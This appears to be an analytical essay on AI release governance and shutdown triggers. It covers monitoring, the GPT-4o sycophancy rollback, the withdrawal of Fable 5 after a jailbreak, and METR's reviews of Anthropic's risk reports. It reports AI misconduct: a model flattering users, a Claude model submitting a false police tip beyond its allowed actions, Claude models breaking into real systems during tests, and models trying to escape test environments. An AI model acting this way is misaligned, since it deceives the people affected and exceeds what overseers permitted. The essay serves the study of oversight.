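| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of tasks that users have to repeat |
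| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Failed requests and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its answers good? | Users approving deletions without reading them |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Jailbreaks that work, and blocked requests per account |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Uses that break the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people broadly? | Loss of skills among heavy users |

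The signals come from several sources, and each misses some faults. User reports arrive quickly when a fault annoys people, but users are unlikely to report a fault that they enjoy or that harms someone else. Participants in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

Automatic flags can act before any harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But a flag detects only the kinds of trouble its designers thought of.

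Investigators can also look for patterns across a whole account if the developer has kept the account's records. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule covers both Fable 5 and Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the rule has "real costs".

Outside researchers can also report faults if they know where to send them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a programme for reporting jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for security research, and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Such channels are not yet standard. One participant in NIST's workshops still found it unclear where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

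Incident databases collect cases from many companies, so a developer can learn from a rival's mistake. But Rao and colleagues found that each database uses its own criteria, and participants complained that coverage depends heavily on news reports. Companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. A developer can use these databases to decide what to monitor, but they are too slow and patchy to trigger a shutdown.

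Participants in NIST's workshops also said it was unclear what the plan is once someone detects an anomaly, and asked who has the power to act on it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

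OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy, which none of the launch tests measured. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

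A larger trial would probably have had the same result. OpenAI judged its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used in training and which had helped make the model more flattering, so a more flattering model could score better. A developer should judge a trial by at least one measure that it did not use in training.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Users therefore had some version of the faulty model for up to five days.

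OpenAI then changed its launch criteria. Its tests for hallucination and deception had mostly been used to track progress, not to block launches. It committed to treating hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to stop a launch, even if A/B test results are good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or testers' judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

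These are sensible changes, but OpenAI did not say how strong testers' objections must be to delay a launch. A team with good metrics and a few uneasy testers could still justify launching. A firmer rule would let a set number of testers, say two out of ten, force a delay.

### How delay limits what a trigger can prevent

OpenAI noticed its mistake within days partly because so many people could see it. Faults that no user sees can last much longer.

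On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026). The company had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms. The model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description of the killer.

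On 28 September, Anthropic discovered a false tip that Claude had submitted to the Philadelphia police 72 days earlier. It told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip, which their website had marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. In the Philadelphia case, the spam label did more to limit the impact than Anthropic's monitoring did.

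Even a strict rule, such as cutting a model's web access after any false statement to a public authority, would not have helped during those 72 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic eventually turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

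If a customer's copy of Fable had sent the tip, Anthropic would have deleted the record after 30 days, six weeks before anyone looked for it, unless something had prompted the company to keep it longer.

Searches of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, which found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search left out some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged in the first pass, because a person reading one a minute would have needed about 77 working years. The scan found no further cases as serious as the four. Anthropic discovered the police tip 19 days after publishing this result. It considers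 the tip much less severe, so the discovery does not contradict the result, but a search for break-ins may easily miss a lie on a web form.

Heron shows how much delay matters. Suppose a fault causes harm once in a million sessions, counting each of Heron's tasks as a session. The 50 vetted organisations run 12,500 sessions a day, so they would encounter the fault about once every 80 days. On general release, with 12.5 million sessions a day, the fault would cause harm 12.5 times a day on average. The table gives the expected number of harmful cases for different delays.

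| Time until shutdown | 50 organisations | General release |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Five days, as with GPT-4o | 0.06 | 63 |
| 72 days, as with the police tip | 0.9 | 900 |

If a new model would have replaced Heron after 180 days anyway, the fault would have caused 2,250 harmful cases on general release. A trigger that fires after five days prevents 97% of them, but one that fires after 72 days prevents only 60%.

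Monitoring also misses cases. If it catches a share d of them, an average of 1/d cases occur up to and including the first one it catches. With r cases a day and T days between that first catch and the shutdown, the expected total is

N = 1/d + r × T.

Suppose Heron's monitoring catches one case in ten and the developer needs five days to act. On general release, about 10 cases would be expected by the time monitoring catches one, and another 62.5 before the developer acts, for a total of about 73. Catching half of all cases would cut the total to about 65, while acting within an hour instead would cut it to about 11. Among the 50 organisations, nearly all the expected harm comes from missed cases, because the delay adds almost nothing. A developer should therefore focus on thorough detection during a limited release and on acting quickly after a general one.

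If a single case would be a catastrophe, the developer has to block the action before it happens, as Anthropic's real-time classifier does.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive under US export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

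Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable, which it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Customers could still use its other models.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the same exploit.

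If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. The tests come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, although it reviewed the evidence with both Amazon and the government. The government may have had other reasons that it did not publish.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, about 19 days after the shutdown. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It did not say which of these promises, if any, the government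 had required.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government "to address risks associated with the Covered Models" (Fortune, 2026). When he announced the full return, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Another developer could not tell from either phrase what would get its model suspended or restored.

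On the public evidence, withdrawing the whole model was disproportionate to the fault. Anthropic could have added the classifier while Fable stayed in service, as developers routinely do with narrow jailbreaks. The episode also shows that a developer can restrict access by a given criterion only if it has prepared to check that criterion. If Anthropic had already verified nationality, most of its American customers could have kept the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. Users would lose some privacy, and the checks would not stop an attacker who borrows an American's account.

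Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would make it easier to match the response to the severity of the jailbreak, if someone other than the affected developer does the scoring.

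### Writing the triggers

A trigger should specify the signal, the response, who may order the response and the deadline. The triggers below are illustrative examples for Heron on general release.

| Signal | Response | Who may order it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or more damaging actions in a day | Pause expansion and investigate | Engineer on duty | One hour |
| Several damaging actions through the same tool | Switch off that tool for everyone | Engineer on duty | 15 minutes |
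| A universal jailbreak | Limit risky functions to verified users until a fix works | Security lead on duty | Four hours |
| Any unauthorised break-in to an outside system | Withdraw Heron and move users to the earlier model | Engineer or security lead on duty | 30 minutes |

Someone with the power to act has to be on duty at all times. The export directive arrived late on a Friday afternoon, OpenAI patched GPT-4o on a Sunday night, and Haiku sent its tip at 11:27 p.m. on a Saturday. One person should be able to stop the model, but restoring it should take more people and a written explanation of what has changed, because repeating the harm is worse than losing some hours of service to a mistaken shutdown.

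If alarms sound too often, staff stop taking them seriously. At Heron's limit, the developer would expect an average of 12.5 damaging actions a day, but the daily count varies by chance. An alarm set at 15 would go off on more than a quarter of days even if nothing new was wrong. An alarm set at 25 would give a false alarm about once every two years, and if a new fault doubled the rate, it would still catch the fault within two days on average. The developer can use a count of 15 to prompt a routine review the next morning and save the urgent alarm for 25.

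### Customers, older versions and stolen copies

A business that has built a model into its payroll system cannot switch to another one in half an hour. Fable was withdrawn after three days on sale, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model after a year would do far more damage, and the developer would be more reluctant to do it. Anthropic avoided this problem in the autumn by delaying releases while it improved its classifiers. When a developer does release a model, it should name the fallback at launch and let customers test their software with it. Before withdrawing the model, it should look for a partial fix, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before starting the slower rollback.

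The fallback may have weaker safeguards than the model it replaces. If OpenAI had to withdraw GPT-6 Astra, the obvious substitute would be GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused far fewer requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests and often attacked decoys that Astra left alone. But Sol is much worse at breaking into software, so switching to it could still be worthwhile if the concern were a sophisticated cyberattack, though it would make little sense if the concern were unauthorised actions. Developers should keep testing the fallback against new jailbreaks and run their latest misuse classifiers on it, even when few people use it.

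Withdrawing a model does not affect copies outside the developer's control. Published weights are "impossible to retract", as one participant told NIST, and a thief can keep running a stolen model after the developer shuts down the hosted version. A short shutdown may still be right if the thief got in through the hosted version, but a long one would keep defenders from using the model to find and patch vulnerabilities while the thief kept using it to attack them. The developer would do better to restore defenders' access first and tell them what the thief can now do.

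## Who makes the decision and who checks it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide whether their own models have met the criteria for release, though they also want to sell those models. Boards, outside evaluators and governments can check each decision, but they often see it only after the company has made it.

### Inside the three companies

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, company experts draft the regular risk report and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether development or release can go ahead. Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the colleagues' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no shares in Anthropic who help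 choose its board.

The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. Anthropic would then be conceding that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, while arguing that its own models add little to that risk. A company can easily abuse that argument, so requiring more approvals makes sense. But the clause does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a major role.

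Between risk reports, the officer approves the release of a significantly more capable model. Anthropic publishes an analysis with the model, but the policy does not require this analysis to go through the same steps as a full report.

Employees can object to a release but cannot block it. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted risk report. Employees can also report breaches of the policy anonymously and take complaints about the officer to a board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. An internal check in 2024 found procedural lapses, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of tests three days late and run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

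Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. A board committee on safety and security can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI is rewriting them.

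Under Google DeepMind's framework, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. The framework does not name a single person who is accountable for the decision, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad one.

### Why the people who set the limit should not be the ones who ship

Suppose that delaying a model by two weeks would cost its developer $200 million in sales but remove a 1% chance of a cyberattack that costs other people $50 billion. The expected damage from the attack is $500 million, so the delay is worthwhile. But if the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $50 million, and it would expect to make more money by releasing the model now.

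Even honest executives can get this decision wrong. The evidence about a new model is usually ambiguous, and people under pressure to launch tend to read it favourably, much as OpenAI trusted GPT-4o's popularity over its testers' unease. NIST's advice to involve assessors who did not build the system helps with the evidence, but someone still has to decide how to act on it.

A board is only a partial check, because directors answer to shareholders who gain from the same sales. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, and in April 2026 they gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. They may need that power, because by late October Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

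Anthropic separates the two jobs when it changes its policy. The chief executive and the officer can propose changes, but the board has to approve them after consulting the Trust, so the two executives cannot rewrite a threshold on their own to fit a model they want to release. However, the officer also interprets the policy, which can matter as much as changing it when a threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help" someone make a weapon.

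A clearer division would have the board or trustees set the threshold and a safety team gather the evidence. The chief executive could release a model only with the agreement of a safety officer who reports to the board, so either of them could hold a release. The drawback is an occasional unnecessary delay while the board settles a disagreement.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR examine its reasoning several times. The most revealing review concerned misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its case on this subject with eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others are that monitoring and similar measures would probably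 prevent much of the harm if a model misbehaved.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the report's public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

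METR therefore agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with much of the argument for it. This matters for the next release decision, because a model that is safe only due to its limited capabilities stops being safe as it becomes more capable. If Anthropic's methods might miss that change, getting the same result from the same tests should not reassure anyone.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Although Anthropic let the criticism appear, a company's right to veto publication weakens the evidence from outside reviews in general, because readers may never learn about a review that a company suppressed.

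Reviews can improve a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) assessed what Anthropic's February report said about models that automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

METR also published two pieces on automated research on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could have missed this partly because the public and private versions of the August report differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research,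 "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

METR then made its own estimate. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty.

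With errors this large, nobody can tell whether a company is just above or just below a threshold of two. This matters at Anthropic because its policy defines the main threshold for automated research partly as a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Once models cross that threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that it redacts heavily. Before then, the review is optional unless the Trust requests one. When Anthropic can't tell whether its models have crossed the threshold, it should assume they have, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

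Readers cannot check METR's estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

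### Evaluators inside the building

On 15 October Anthropic went further, announcing that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

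Evaluators with inside access can learn things that published reports don't show. For its study of research speed, METR learned when unreleased models had become available to most of Anthropic's staff. Outsiders see only launch dates, so they can't tell how long a model has been in use inside the company before the first release gate. But METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself during the study, which ran from August to late October, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

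Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed ties that might require an accountant to give up a client's audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

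Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, which has legal powers, while a company can simply dismiss METR. Staffing is also a constraint, since six people have to choose carefully what to examine at a company that recently searched 481 million transcripts in a single investigation. The charge about independence fits poorly with what METR has published, since a friendly reviewer would be unlikely to call Anthropic's report far from adequate. The evaluators are best seen as a source of information that can make a bad decision embarrassing but can't prevent it.

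Their value therefore depends on how much they can publish. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she asks evaluators to publish as much of the evidence itself as possible. Rival companies could then copy what works, scientists with no stake in the industry could draw their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work. The heavy redactions in November, six weeks after Cotra's essay, withheld far more than she recommends.

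Other developers have allowed outside review for shorter periods. Early in 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Companies can evidently allow useful outside review without withholding most of the evidence, at least on some subjects.

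### What governments can do at the gate

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Early access to new models for the government | Early access alone is not a veto |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | No, the commitments are voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report at release and reports of serious incidents | No, it demands disclosure |
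| New York's RAISE Act | Similar disclosure | No |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, and cooperation with the European Commission | Yes, but without approval in advance |

The US government has relied on requests, though the GPT-5.6 preview showed how much influence these can have. Early access gives the government time to test a model and raise concerns before customers have it. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but did not release it publicly. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which test results would lead officials to object. When the government forced models off the market in June, it used export controls, which were designed for a different purpose.

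The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors will start work before the standards are settled, and the deadlines give them no power over a release.

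California's law, SB 53, is compulsory but gives the state no power to approve or block a model. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of SB 53 led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this modest design. Regulating too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 leaves companies to manage their risks, requires them to disclose how they do so and lets the state check, which should produce evidence for better laws later. The study describes the law as a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating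 models, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The legal duty to follow a published framework gives companies a reason to promise less in the document the state can enforce. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on the models it uses internally. Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document. A state that wants to know how a company makes release decisions should therefore ask for both documents and an explanation of every difference.

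California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, which contains no such ban.

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so these powers mainly apply after release.

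### When a rival releases without safeguards

A developer with demanding thresholds may lose customers to one with none. OpenAI's framework therefore lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

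Anthropic accounts for competition differently. It recommends measures for the whole industry but commits to some of them only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell. It argues that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote in July that this situation had not yet arisen.

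The argument is sound within limits, because one developer's safeguards prevent little harm when attackers can use an equally capable model that has none.

But if the rival repairs its safeguards three months later, after the second developer has dropped its own, attackers will switch to the second developer's model and the risk will stay the same. The rival can then cite that model as a reason to relax its safeguards again. A competitor clause could therefore make a threshold ineffective even when both companies follow their own policies, because neither has to restore its safeguards first.

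A safer clause would let the developer relax a particular safeguard only while the rival's model remained available and unprotected, and would require an outside evaluator to confirm both. Anthropic already requires the board and the Trust to approve decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk, and it must publish an analysis of how competitors affected its reasoning. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the rival is also worth copying, though it requires little if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

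Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* identifies flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's release hold in the autumn shows that competitive pressure does not always determine when a model is released, but no published rule required the hold.

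### Should governments test models before release?

If companies can't be relied on to hold back while others go ahead, a law could make all of them wait. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that the law require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies would still test their own models, and qualified outsiders would check them. Government testers would focus on models that define the frontier, where the risks are least understood and secret information about threats is most useful.

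Microsoft also wants laws that give governments further powers in advance. Officials could begin by demanding information, more tests or conditions on deployment, and could eventually restrict access to computing power. Microsoft sells AI models and has invested in OpenAI, so it has a commercial interest in the details. It also calls for governments to build on existing industry standards, which would give companies like Microsoft an early say in what the tests require.

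In his November essay, Amodei lists five elements of a possible law: testing and auditing, risk assessments, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and measures to slow frontier AI development as a whole. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

Anthropic's earlier draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Calvin called this an enormously high bar, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better. Microsoft's plan instead requires the developer to wait until the government has tested the model. Evidence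 about new models is so often ambiguous that the choice between releasing and waiting by default would settle many decisions.

One objection to mandatory testing is delay, but a government could let vetted organisations use the model while it ran its tests. Only general release would have to wait, and developers often leave weeks between those stages anyway. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about eleven weeks, so a three-month test would finish after the model had become outdated. If nobody could use the model until then, customers would lose useful improvements, and defenders would lose time to repair their software.

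Political control is a more serious worry, because officials who can delay a model can favour one company or punish another. Anthropic has already clashed publicly with the US Department of War, and a government in dispute with a supplier would be tempted to find fault with its next model. The current informal process has the same weakness and lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a law could require. The worry is therefore as much a reason to replace that process as to avoid testing.

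Governments may also lack the expertise to test models. If six developers each released four frontier models a year, and a thorough test took one government team six weeks, the government would need three teams to test all 24 models. Governments compete with companies for the same few specialists. One person who worked on the Carnegie study of California's law has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that handles emergencies.

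Even experts with good access may not reach a clear answer. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research speed and could not rule out that it was 1.3 times the old pace or that it was three times the old pace. A testing law therefore has to specify what happens when the result is unclear. Keeping the model off the market would let officials block almost any release by asking for more tests, while allowing general release would give developers a reason to make testing difficult.

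The best compromise is to keep a model with an unclear result in limited release. The government would publish its criteria beforehand and have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to finish its tests. To extend the restriction, it would have to give written reasons, which the developer could quickly challenge in court. Vetted defenders would keep their access throughout. For open weights, which developers can't recall after release, the law should put the burden of proof on the developer and require a clear result before publication.
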